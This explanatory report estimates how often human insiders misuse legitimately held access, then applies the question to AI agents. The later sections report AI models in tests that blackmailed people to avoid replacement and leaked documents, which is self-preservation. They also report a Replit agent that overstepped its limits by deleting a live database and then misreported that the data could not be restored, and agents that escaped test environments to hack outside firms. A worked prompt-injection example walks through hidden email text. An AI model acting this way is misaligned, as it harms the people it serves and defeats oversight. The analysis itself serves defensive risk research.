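Verizon points out that governments often have to report more types of incidents, and in more detail, than private companies do. Its government data also comes from relatively few contributors, so a single one can have a large effect on the results. The high figure may therefore be due more to how incidents are reported than to how civil servants behave.

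The numbers were much smaller elsewhere. In education, internal actors took part in 22% of breaches and mistakes made up 16%, so misuse very likely made up no more than 6%. In retail, internal actors took part in only 1% of 806 breaches, or about eight cases.

Finance had 1,300 breaches, of which 12% involved insiders, mostly by accident. In CERT's collection, by contrast, finance and insurance firms are the largest group of victims. The two sources likely differ because much bank fraud discloses no data, so Verizon does not count it as a breach.

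### Insiders who went beyond their access

Nearly everyone in Verizon's Privilege Misuse category had legitimate access by definition, so its figures can't show how often dishonest insiders stay within their access and how often they exceed it. CERT's cases also included insiders who lacked authorized access, so it could report rates of authorized access, which ranged from 43% for saboteurs to 88% for those who stole business information.

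A comparable rate would need to use all deliberate breaches by insiders as its denominator, including those in which they hacked into systems. The 2025 report provides enough data for a rough estimate. Of the 2,199 breaches with an internal actor, about 1,420 were mistakes and 680 were privilege misuse, which leaves about 100. Even if all 100 involved insiders hacking into systems, misuse would still account for 87% of the deliberate cases.

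This figure is probably too high as an estimate of how often insiders use access they are entitled to. It leaves out former employees, who were responsible for most of the sabotage in CERT's cases, because Verizon counts them as external. The patterns are also too coarse to separate every method. A case could fall under Privilege Misuse even if an employee copied some files through their own account and others through a coworker's. But some of the 100 remaining breaches were surely lost devices, and excluding those would raise the figure.

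A researcher could count some cases more carefully using Verizon's public set of VERIS records, which is drawn from published sources. This would mean going through the deliberate insider cases, adding those involving former employees, and checking whose account each person used. Many of the sources would probably lack that detail, as CERT found with its own press reports.

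## What the figures add up to and what they cannot show

In the studies by CERT and the Secret Service, the share of insiders who had authorized access or used their own login ranges from 30% to 88%. Much of that range arises because the studies covered different crimes and measured access differently.

| Study | Years of cases | Cases | Crime | Access measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randazzo and colleagues | 1996–2002 | 23 | Mostly fraud | Active account | 78% |
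| Randazzo and colleagues | 1996–2002 | 18 with data | Mostly fraud | Own username and password | 56% |
| Kowalski, Conway and colleagues | 1996–2002 | 36 | Mostly fraud | Authorized access at the time | 85% |
| Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore | 1996–2002 | 52 | Mostly sabotage | Authorized access at the time | 50% |
| Keeney and colleagues | 1996–2002 | 49 | Sabotage | Authorized access at the time | 43% |
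| Cappelli and colleagues | 1996–2007 | 80 | Sabotage | Own username and password | 30% |
| Cappelli and colleagues | 1996–2007 | 77 | Fraud and sale of data | Authorized access | Over 75% |
| Cappelli and colleagues | 1996–2007 | 77 | Fraud and sale of data | Own username and password | 85% |
| Cappelli and colleagues | 1996–2007 | 24 | Theft of business information | Authorized access to the information | 88% |
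| Cummings and colleagues | 2005–2012 | 67 | Fraud | Previously authorized access | 78% at most |

Authorized access was common among insiders who committed fraud or stole business information, but much less common among saboteurs. The table omits Verizon's figures because they are not comparable with the others.

### An overall estimate

CERT's 2009 guide has no single figure for all insider crime, but it contains most of what is needed to calculate one. The overall share is an average of the shares for each crime, weighted by the number of cases:

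P = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n is the number of cases of a crime and p is the share of those cases with authorized access. Cappelli and colleagues counted 80 cases of sabotage, 77 of fraud or sale of data, and 24 of theft of business information. For sabotage they state only that most insiders lacked authorized access, so the calculation has to borrow the 43% from the 2005 sabotage study:

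(80 × 0.43 + 77 × 0.75 + 24 × 0.88) / 181 ≈ 113 / 181 ≈ 63%

Using the 30% of saboteurs who logged in as themselves instead brings the total down to about 57%.

The total of 181 counts five cases twice because each involved two crimes, so there were 176 separate cases. One insider, for example, deleted more than 10 billion files from his company's servers after arranging to profit from the fall in its share price. Counting each case once would change the 63% by at most about two percentage points. The calculation also leaves out 17 thefts with other motives, for which the guide gives no access figure.

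A more serious problem is that the inputs measure different things. The 88% refers to access to the particular information stolen, the 43% to access to a system or network, and the 30% to the login used. The only measure available for both of the larger groups is whether insiders used their own username and password. About 24 saboteurs and 65 fraudsters did so, or 57% of the 157 cases in those groups. The guide has no such figure for the 24 thefts of business information, so the share for all three crimes could be anywhere from 49% to 63%, depending on how many of those thieves used their own login.

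Whether insiders were entitled to the access they used is a stricter test. Based on the published percentages, the share of cases that meet it could be 4% to 43% for sabotage, 60% to 75% for fraud, and 79% to 88% for theft of business information. Weighting these in the same way gives an overall range of 38% to 63%. The 63% is better read as a ceiling for this set of cases than as a best guess, because it assumes the highest possible figure for every crime. The 38% is just as unlikely, because it assumes the lowest.

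Even if the cases were a random sample, the 63% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The margin is 1.96 × √(Σw²p(1 − p)/n), where w is each crime's share of the total. For sabotage, n is 49 because the 43% comes from the smaller 2005 study.

### How the crime mix changes the total

Sabotage made up 44% of the 2009 cases, which pulls the overall share down. CERT's later collections contain proportionally more fraud.

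The 2021 guide by Gardner and colleagues includes a diagram of incidents involving fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property, or some combination of them. The three largest groups, presumably the incidents involving only one of these crimes, number 659, 189 and 146. The 659 are almost certainly frauds, since fraud was already CERT's largest category in 2011. The other two groups are similar enough in size that it matters little which one is sabotage. The groups add up to 1,079, but the diagram's stated total is 1,314, so the other 235 incidents probably involved none of the three crimes.

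The next table applies the 2009 access shares to three crime mixes. The 2011 counts come from Hanley and colleagues.

| Crime mix | Fraud | Sabotage | Theft of business information | Overall share, with sabotage at 43% | Overall share, with sabotage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 77 | 80 | 24 | 63% | 57% |
| 2011 | 168 | 120 | 83 | 68% | 63% |
| 2021 | 659 | 146 or 189 | 189 or 146 | 71–73% | 68–71% |

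The estimate rises by about ten percentage points between the first row and the last because the mix of crimes in CERT's collection changed, while the share for each crime stayed the same. The comparison is approximate because in 2012 CERT replaced the category "theft or modification for financial gain" with "fraud", and "theft for business advantage" with "theft of IP".

An organization that wants a planning figure would do better to start from the crimes it is likely to face. Cappelli and colleagues found that theft or alteration of data for money was most common in banking and finance, while sabotage and theft for business advantage were concentrated in IT and telecommunications. A bank could reasonably expect the share of its incidents that involve legitimately held access to be near the 75% for fraud. A software company worried mainly about angry administrators should expect a much lower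 share and put more effort into closing accounts.

### Whether newer figures exist

The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) draws on 1,154 malicious incidents, about six times as many as the 2009 guide. Its statistics cover the type of crime and the victim's industry, but not how many insiders had authorized access. The statistics in the 2021 guide don't cover access either, though they include financial losses, the stresses that preceded incidents, and the ways insiders removed data or damaged systems.

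The 2021 guide lists "Misuse of Authorized Access" as a type of incident, alongside fraud, sabotage and theft of intellectual property. A count of that type would not show how often insiders misuse authorized access, because the other types can involve it too. A payroll manager who pays an invented employee misuses authorized access, but her case would normally be classified as fraud. The separate type probably covers misuse that fits none of the others, such as looking up a neighbor's records out of curiosity.

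The best available shares for each crime therefore come from cases that are at least 14 years old. Remote work, online services and automated account management have spread since then and could have raised or lowered the shares. CERT could probably produce newer figures from its case files.

### Shared cases and missing cases

The studies in the first table overlap, so their combined total of 408 cases counts many incidents more than once. The three sector studies and the 2005 sabotage study all drew on the same 149 cases. The 2009 guide reused those cases and added about 100 newer ones. Adding the 67 insider frauds from 2012 gives at most about 320 different incidents.

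Two of these studies may have similar results only because they cover the same people. The 2012 fraud study, whose cases all date from 2005 or later, is the closest thing to an independent check. Its result was similar to the 2009 one, but the same research program produced both, and the Secret Service supplied many of the files. The sabotage and trade secret figures have no comparable check.

Publications that repeat a study's figures can make the evidence look broader than it is. *One quarter of financial fraud incidents*, a page on a website about password research, repeats three access figures from the 2004 banking study. According to its headline, the criminal used someone else's account or privileges in a quarter of financial fraud incidents. But the underlying 26% covers all 23 banking incidents, including eight that were not fraud. Among incidents with login data, the share was a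 third.

The incidents that never reached CERT are a larger problem than the ones it counted twice. CERT had collected about 250 cases by January 2009, covering more than a decade. In the 2007 *E-Crime Watch Survey*, which Cappelli and colleagues cite, 49% of respondents had experienced at least one deliberate insider incident in the previous year.

Cummings and colleagues list several reasons why employers and prosecutors do not pursue cases: such cases are hard to prosecute, small losses may not justify the cost, convictions often bring mild sentences, and publicity can hurt the employer. Cases that reach court may be those with large losses and a good chance of recovering the money, or those in which the employer needed the police to search, arrest or otherwise stop someone.

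This selection could bias the access figures in either direction. Investigators identified most insiders through system logs, and an insider who logged in under their own name is easier to identify than one who used a shared account. Some of CERT's cases could not go to trial because the employer had mishandled its logs. Prosecuted cases may therefore overrepresent insiders who used their own accounts.

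The need for police powers could have the opposite effect, making authorized access look rarer than it is. An employer can often stop a dishonest clerk by dismissing them, and may prefer to do so quietly. Dismissal can't stop a former administrator who keeps breaking in, so the employer has more reason to call the police, and the files would then include too many former employees. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so there is no sound way to correct for them.

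The cases behind these shares are also all from the United States. CERT had begun collecting incidents from other countries by 2018 but did not include them in that year's analysis. Laws on monitoring and dismissing staff differ between countries, which could affect who keeps access and who gets caught.

### Attempts that permissions stopped

Even a complete and unbiased record of insider crimes would not show how well permissions work, because it would leave out most of the attempts that permissions prevented.

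Suppose insiders make 1,000 attempts at fraud, theft or sabotage, and permission checks stop 900 of them. Of the 100 that succeed, 70 use entitled access and 30 get around the permissions, for instance with a coworker's password. A researcher studying the successful crimes would correctly report that 70% used entitled access. But permissions stopped 90% of all the attempts, so the 70% figure does not mean they are useless against most dishonest insiders.

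The share in the record depends on how many unentitled attempts the permissions stop. If E is the number of attempts that use entitled access, U the number that do not, and s the share of U that permissions stop, then

recorded share = E / (E + U(1 − s))

In the example, E is 70 and U is 930. The table keeps those numbers fixed and changes only the quality of the permissions.

| Unentitled attempts stopped | Crimes that succeed | Recorded share using entitled access |
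|---|---|---|
| 0 of 930 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 465 of 930 | 535 | 13% |
| 900 of 930 | 100 | 70% |
| 930 of 930 | 70 | 100% |

The recorded share rises as permissions improve. If an organization's permissions never failed, all of its insider crimes would involve access the insider was entitled to. A high share can therefore be a sign that permissions are working well.

In the 2005 sabotage study, about 21 of the 49 insiders had authorized access, and about 13 more had left their jobs but could still get in because nobody had disabled their access. If prompt revocation had prevented all 13 of those attacks, 36 would have remained, and the share with authorized access would have risen from 43% to 58%. Permissions would have looked less useful even though the employers would have been safer.

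In principle, the early studies could include failed attempts. Randazzo and colleagues defined an incident to include an unauthorized attempt to view, change or delete information. But a blocked attempt usually leaves only a log entry and rarely reaches the news, the courts or the Secret Service.

The 900 in the example is invented. The real number could be much smaller, and it would be hard to find out. An employer could count refused requests, but most are probably innocent, such as when someone mistypes a password or tries to open the wrong folder. The count would also miss people who never try because they know their account doesn't have access to the data.

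A refused request may also delay a crime rather than prevent it, because the insider may find another way in. Cummings and colleagues describe a lead software developer at a credit card company that gave customers reward points for using their cards. The software did not let corporate accounts earn points, because their large volume of purchases would have produced a huge number. To get around this restriction, the developer guessed a coworker's password and used the account to install a backdoor that linked his own accounts to those of several companies. He collected about 46 million points and turned some of them into $300,000 before the company's fraud investigators caught him.

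If a study measures entitled access accurately, the recorded share still shows what proportion of the crimes that occurred would have passed a permission check with fully up-to-date records. It can't show how many more crimes there would have been without the check.

### Access the job did not require

Employers often grant more access than a job requires, so an insider who misused authorized access may not have needed it. Tighter permissions could have prevented crimes that depended on the excess.

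Cummings and colleagues describe a loan processor at a bank who could read and change any loan record. She took out two legitimate loans from her employer, totaling $39,000. She then used her access several times to increase the loan amounts and withdrew the difference. She stole about $112,000 before a routine audit found that documents were missing from her loan file.

Her access was authorized and changing loan records was part of her normal duties, so her access would count as legitimate under nearly every measure. But her job did not require her to change her own loans. Blocking employees from editing their own accounts would have stopped this method without getting in the way of her work. The researchers recommend strict limits of this kind, including on the accounts of employees' immediate families.

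The 2012 study contains two statements about permissions that seem to conflict. Cummings and colleagues write that limiting employees to the access their duties require "may have prevented several of the cases". They also write that no amount of intrusion detection, database triggers or system hardening "will defend against an insider with authorized access to data". (A database trigger is a rule that runs automatically when someone changes a record.)

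The two statements are compatible if they refer to different stages. Least privilege limits the access an employee receives. Hardening a system keeps out people who lack access, so it does little about someone who already has it. An employer can reduce the number of crimes by granting less access, but it still has to deal with people who misuse the access they have.

But the statement about hardening goes too far. A database trigger could have compared the loan processor's name with the borrower's and blocked the change or alerted someone. The same study acknowledges that automatic alerts to fraud specialists, together with access controls, would have worked in several cases. The statement is much more convincing for someone like the branch manager who sold customers' details, because he had ordinary reasons to open customer records and could pass on what he read by phone.

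How much access counts as excess also depends on how finely a system can divide it. A call center agent needs only the record of the customer on the line, but any customer might call. The agent therefore needs access to every record if the system can grant access only by job title, but most of that access is excess if the system can open a record just for the length of a call.

Suppose that 75 of every 100 insider frauds involve authorized access, in line with the 2009 figure. The number that least privilege could prevent depends on how many of the 75 relied on access the job did not require:

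- If none did, least privilege would prevent none of the 75.
- If a third did, it could prevent 25 and leave 50.
- If two-thirds did, it could prevent 50 and leave 25.

No published study appears to measure that proportion. Cummings and colleagues report that they often see privileges build up over years of employment, but they do not count the cases in which this mattered. Their definition of authorized use requires the insider to have acted within normal duties, which suggests that many of these insiders needed at least some of their access. This is not conclusive, because the loan processor would meet the definition too. The 69% of government insider activity that researchers linked to access control problems does not measure the proportion either, because that category covers much more than excess access.

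The CERT National Insider Threat Center makes a much broader claim in its 2018 guide, that its recommended practices would have prevented or detected the attacks in its collection. But the claim covers 21 practices, from hiring checks to backups, and does not separate prevention from detection, so it does not show what least privilege alone would have achieved.

To measure the excess, researchers would have to review the authorized cases and judge whether each insider could have done the job without the permission that made the crime possible, and they would not always agree. Cummings and colleagues ask whether a branch manager should be able to make the same account transfers as a teller, and answer only that "perhaps" the manager should. A manager may need that access twice a year, when a teller is ill.

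Judging whether an insider needed a particular permission could be less subjective with records of how other employees used it. If nobody else in the same job had used the permission for a year, the insider probably did not need it either. If colleagues used it every day, removing it would have prevented the crime but also stopped their work. Researchers would need the employer's access logs to make this comparison, and court files seldom include the activity of employees who did nothing wrong.

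## AI agents that misused access they had been given

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools and systems it has been given access to. Like an employee, an agent can do harm by exceeding that access or using it for something its owner never intended. There is much less evidence on agents than on people, and it comes mostly from laboratory tests and a few incidents that made the news.

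### What access an agent holds

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop might give it an email account to read customers' messages and a key (a long secret code that a program uses in place of a password) for the order database. It would also give the agent tools, which are functions the model can call, such as "look up an order" or "refund up to $100". When the agent calls a tool, the system checks the permissions of the account or key, as it would for a clerk. If the check passes, the refund goes out whether or not the shop owed the customer anything.

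The shop would probably also write instructions, such as "never refund a gift card". The agent could still refund one unless the shop blocked gift cards in the refund tool itself, just as a clerk can break a rule that exists only as policy.

Some agents already have access to very sensitive material. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, lists examples from the US military. The military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data, and other AI models run on classified networks.

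The six access measures from the studies of people also suit agents, though the last three work less well.

| Access measure | Question about the agent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ever authorized | Did anyone ever give the agent access? | – |
| Active account | Was its account or key still valid? | – |
| Authorized for the data or function | Did its permissions cover the thing it took or changed? | – |
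| Own username and password | Did it use the account or key issued to it? | Many agents work through an employee's account, so the logs may not separate the two |
| Ordinary user commands only | Did it use its tools in the usual way? | Writing programs is ordinary work for a coding agent |
| Normal duties | Was the act of a kind that its task called for? | Tasks are often loosely worded |

### Blackmail and leaks in Anthropic's 2025 tests

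The best-known evidence that a model might misuse its access without any outsider's help comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes the original scenario from the document Anthropic published with Claude 4. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced by a new AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

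In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company and had access to company email for its work. Anthropic called the resulting behavior "agentic misalignment". The table gives the blackmail rates that NDTV and iAfrica reported.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | Main |
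| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | Adjusted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | Adjusted |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | Adjusted |

Anthropic left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because the models misread the prompts and made up details. Their low rates come from a modified scenario, so these rates do not show that the two models would have behaved better than the others in the original scenario.

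In another test, the models could leak confidential documents. All 16 did so in at least some runs, but the rates varied more than for blackmail. According to LawAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked in 99% or 100%. The models with the lowest rates had the same conflict between their goal and the user's, yet nearly always kept the documents confidential, so LawAI goes too far in concluding that such a conflict is enough to make a model resort to subterfuge.

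The models that sent blackmail emails used access they were entitled to. Anthropic had given them the mailbox for their work, and sending email is an ordinary use of it, so a permission check would not have blocked any of the threats. The threats fail only the test of whether the models were carrying out their normal duties, and applying that test requires reading the emails.

It is tempting to set the 96% beside CERT's finding that over 75% of insider fraudsters used authorized access, but the two figures answer different questions. If M stands for misconduct and E for the use of entitled access, then

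- the studies of people estimate P(E | M), the share of known offenders who used entitled access;
- the blackmail test estimates P(M | scenario), the share of runs in which the model misbehaved after researchers had set up a particular temptation.

In the blackmail test, 100% of the misuse involved legitimately held access by design, because the researchers gave the model access to the mailbox and it didn't need to break into anything. The test therefore can't show whether agents are more likely to misuse their own access or to get around its limits.

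The 96% rate also doesn't measure how often agents blackmail people in real deployments. That depends too on how often an agent comes across both a threat to its position and a secret about the person responsible. If this happened in one deployment in a million, a 96% rate would produce about one case of blackmail per million deployments. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the highest figure, and a reader could easily miss that it applies only to an invented situation.

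The models also had only binary options, as NDTV points out, and Anthropic described the misconduct as occurring when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve a goal. The models still failed, because they could have accepted replacement. But most employees facing dismissal can also complain to a manager, negotiate or look for another job, and a test without such options probably overstates how often a model would choose blackmail if it had them.

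### Later tests and other kinds of misconduct

The models in the 2025 study are now well out of date, so their rates should not be applied to current agents. Researchers still use the blackmail scenario. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), a paper on what happens to models when developers reward misbehavior during training, includes it as a test, with another AI model judging the answers.

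Under the judge's instructions, a model commits blackmail only if it contacts the person directly and implies that it will reveal private information unless the person complies. Considering blackmail and deciding against it does not count, nor does passing the information to somebody else without making a threat.

This definition suits a study of coercion, but it is narrower than misuse of access. If an agent read about the affair in the company's email and sent the details to all staff, it would have misused the mailbox, but the judge would not record blackmail. A low blackmail rate therefore does not prove that a model did not use the private information. The rate might also be low only because the model recognized the test. Descriptions of the scenario have been public since mid-2025 and could have entered later models' training data.

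Pistillo and colleagues list several other kinds of misconduct that researchers have observed in tests. The last column of the table below shows whether each kind, as they define it, meets the test of entitled access.

| Behavior | What the model attempts | Would it use entitled access? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | To report information covertly, without informing its developer or user | Yes, if it may read the information and send messages |
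| Sabotage | To tamper with a task or system over which it has power | Usually |
| Covert privilege escalation | To reach a restricted tool without anyone noticing | No |
| Self-exfiltration | To copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model | Probably not |
| Oversight subversion | To change or disable the mechanism that supervises it | Only if someone left the mechanism within its permissions |

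In tests, models have both misused the access they were given and exceeded it. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behavior in a controlled, adversarial test may not carry over to deployment, but they add that occasional anomalies have already occurred outside the laboratory.

### The Replit database deletion

An agent can also do damage by mistake. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. In public posts at the time, he wrote that he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company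 would separate development databases from live ones.

The deletion counts as misuse of legitimately held access under most of the measures. The agent had working access to the database, its permissions covered deletion, and it used an ordinary database command. It broke the code freeze, but the freeze was only an instruction that no permission check enforced.

Researchers would classify the case differently depending on their definition. CERT's 2009 definition of a malicious insider requires intent, so it would exclude an accident even if the definition covered software. The Software Engineering Institute's 2017 definition includes unintentional harm. Verizon would count the case as an incident but not a breach, because the agent destroyed data without disclosing any.

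The case is also a weak example of unavoidable trust, as is the case of the loan processor who could edit her own loans. An agent building an app needs a database for testing, but it seldom needs permission to erase live records. The agent's access was valid at the time, but much of it was more than the task required.

### Prompt injection

An outsider can sometimes steer an agent without stealing a password or touching its settings. In a prompt injection, the outsider places text in material that the agent will read, and the text makes the agent follow the outsider's instructions. With the shop's refund agent, it could work like this:

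1. The outsider sends the shop an email that looks like a complaint. Further down, in white letters on a white background, it tells the reader to forward the last 50 customers' addresses to another account.
2. The agent opens the email because reading complaints is its job.
3. The model receives the shop's instructions and the text of the email together, as one long stream of words. It has no fully reliable way to tell which words come from someone with authority over it.
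4. If the model follows the hidden text, it looks up the addresses and sends them, using its own key and its own tools.

The agent passes each permission check because it is allowed to read orders and send email. The outsider never logs in, so there is no unusual login to detect. Under most of the access measures, this counts as use of legitimately held access, even though the person who planned the theft had none. The nearest human equivalent is an outsider who recruits a clerk to copy customer records, except that the clerk knows about the theft and expects payment.

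### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, partly by using one of its own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied involvement. Binance published its findings on November 3. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, quotes its statement that the attackers' techniques included "compromised internal AI tooling".

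*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of the steps. Binance identified the three engineers only by letters.

| Date | What happened | Whose access the attackers used |
|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who worked on the exchange's wallets, downloaded a malicious copy of a software installer from a search ad. Binance replaced the computer and the credentials, but the attackers had learned what he and his colleagues did | Engineer A's, briefly |
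| September | A fake recruiter persuaded Engineer B to download a coding "assignment" containing malware onto his work computer | Engineer B's |
| October 20 | The attackers reached an internal AI tool through Engineer B's computer and used it in compromising the computers of Engineers A and C | Engineer B's, and perhaps the tool's own |
| October 29 | From Engineer C's computer, they used Engineer A's credentials to install software that ran a malicious script | Engineer C's computer and Engineer A's permission to deploy software |

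Within minutes, Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, were sending cryptocurrency to the attackers.

The AI tool helped the hackers reach two wallet developers' systems on October 20, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The theft came nine days later and relied on stolen credentials. Constantin begins the article by writing that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, which overstates the tool's role.

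It is also unclear what kind of misuse this was. Binance's published account does not describe a prompt injection. The attackers came in through an engineer's computer, so they may simply have used the tool as he could. There are at least two possibilities:

- The tool had its own permission to act on other employees' computers. The attackers would then have turned access that Binance had granted to the tool against Binance.
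- The tool could not act on those computers but gave the attackers a way to pass a malicious file or message to the engineers. It would then have been more like an office chat system, and a different channel might have worked as well.

The first possibility would be a clear case of an outsider misusing access that an agent was entitled to, while the second would provide little evidence about agents. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the first possibility somewhat better, but a company that has just lost $6.3 billion would probably rebuild everything the attackers had touched.

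Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal calls the other steps classic, including the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal also called the hack the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

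The other steps do resemble older attacks, so Segal is probably right about what was new, but that does not settle how much the tool mattered. It helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to the two they needed. Without it, they would have had to find another route, and they had shown they could do so in June, when they reached Engineer A using only a search ad.

Binance may have lost more money to its delay in revoking permissions than to the tool itself. Greig reports that the first transfers took almost $400 million and alerted the company, which then lost time working out on the spot how to revoke access and authorizations. The attackers eventually took $6.34 billion, about 94% of it after those first transfers. Faster revocation could have saved some of that, though Binance has not estimated how much. The company and its partners later froze about $2.85 billion.

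Under CERT's definition, the thieves were outsiders throughout, but at nearly every step after September they relied on computers, credentials or tools that Binance had provided for its own staff.

### Agents that got out of test environments

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organizations rather than misusing access they had been given. Both companies disclosed the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying reporting by Euronews, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three other organizations.

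The European Commission's AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of early December, the office was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month.

These agents exceeded their access. From Hugging Face's side, the OpenAI agent was an outside attacker. Hugging Face had not given it an account for the task, and it got in without authorization, so on that side the incident does not meet even the loosest access measure, "ever authorized".

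From OpenAI's side, the same agent looks more like an insider, because the company had given it access to a test environment. The agent then went beyond the limits of that environment. A researcher who collected reports from victims would therefore classify the case as hacking by outsiders, and one who collected reports from developers could classify it as an insider exceeding authorized access, but neither could count it as misuse of entitled access.

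### Why there is no comparable rate

No published source appears to give a rate for AI agents comparable to CERT's 43% for saboteurs or 88% for thieves of business information. Calculating one would require records of harmful incidents involving agents that show whether each agent's permissions covered what it did.

Existing collections of insider cases are unlikely to show how often AI agents misuse access they have been given. CERT's definition of an insider covers employees, contractors and business partners, and an agent is none of these. Pistillo and colleagues note that most US government definitions also refer to "a person" or to "personnel". It is unclear whether Verizon would class an agent as internal, external or a partner. If an agent working through an employee's account leaked a file, an investigator might record the case under the employee's name.

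Databases of AI incidents include many events in which no agent misused anything. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that labels events as incidents or hazards. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack* (2026), concerns a compromised outside development tool that affected OpenAI's Mac apps. The monitor included it because the event could plausibly have led to harm, although the attack breached no user data. The entry describes no AI agent that used its own access to cause the problem. To calculate a rate of misuse, someone would have to go through such entries one by one, discard most of them, and find out what permissions the agent had in the rest.

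The three incidents described here are too few to estimate how often AI agent incidents involve misuse of legitimately held access. The Replit agent used access it held, while the OpenAI and Anthropic agents went beyond theirs. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for one case out of three would run from about 6% to 79%. The sample is far from random, because a deleted database or an attack on a well-known company is more likely to make the news than an agent quietly reading the wrong file.

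Companies that run agents could produce better figures on misuse of access than employers have had for people. An agent acts through tool calls, and a company can log each call with the key used, the resource requested and whether the permission check passed. The logs could include refused attempts, which are missing from the record of human insiders. Researchers would still have to judge which successful calls were misuse, because a permission log does not show, for example, whether a customer was owed a refund.

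## Whether permission checks alone can safeguard AI agents

The record of human insiders suggests an argument against giving AI agents a permission-only safeguard, meaning permission checks with no review of purpose, second approval, monitoring or audit. It runs as follows:

1. Most recorded insiders who committed fraud or stole business information used access that a permission check would have allowed.
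2. An agent holds access in the same way as an employee.
3. Agents that do harm use permitted access about as often as employees who do harm.
4. So permission checks alone would allow most harmful acts by agents.

It is easy to leave out the claim that agents and employees use permitted access equally often, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

CERT's 2009 figures support the claim about recorded insiders for fraud and theft, the two crimes it names, but not for sabotage. Even for fraud and theft, the figures leave out attempts that permissions stopped and include insiders who had more access than their jobs required.

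### Agents as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues argue that agents pose insider risk as the US government defines it. They reduce the government's definitions to two elements: authorized access to something important, such as a network or a set of files, and an action that can damage national security. The damage need not be intentional, so nobody has to settle whether a model has intentions before treating it as a risk.

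Terry Childs, a network engineer, had legitimate administrative access to San Francisco's fiber-optic network and denied the city control over parts of it. An AI agent running the network would need much the same access and could do the same damage by mistake.

Agents and employees can both have access and cause damage, yet differ in how often they do so, why, and what warning they give. The memo's description of the risk from models as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is therefore fair as a point about definitions but goes too far as a point about behavior.

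In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues that companies should treat AI models as insider risks even if they are not malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. This reasoning would apply even to a model that had never misbehaved in a test.

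Nadella wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, where it can't change or bypass them. A permission check there is harder to evade but reveals no more about the purpose of a request. Nadella therefore also asks for tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, audits that don't rely on the model being audited, and a way for an authorized person to stop a model mid-task. Pistillo and colleagues likewise recommend testing models in the setting where they will work and monitoring them continuously. Both sources support treating agents as insiders, and neither treats permission checks as enough.

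### Why the human percentages do not carry over

Agents differ from employees in ways that could change how often they use permitted access when they do harm.

Agents differ from human insiders in that an outsider can steer them with text alone. The bank branch manager who sold customers' details refused until his father persuaded him, whereas an attacker may only have to send an agent an email. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, warns that agents inherit this weakness from their language models.

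Estimates of how often such attacks work vary widely. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that carefully written injections led four models to misuse their privileges in about 91% of cases when the agents worked step by step, and 79% when they planned first. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a much larger test in which 13 leading models complied with 0.5% to 8.5% of attacks. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about five successes.

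Companies can also run many copies of the same agent. If one email misleads 500 copies, a researcher could record one incident or 500, and that choice could affect the results more than all the other cases in the collection. An agent's speed also matters, mainly because it leaves people less time to step in. Muneeb Akhter took about an hour to delete 96 databases, but an agent with the same access might need only seconds.

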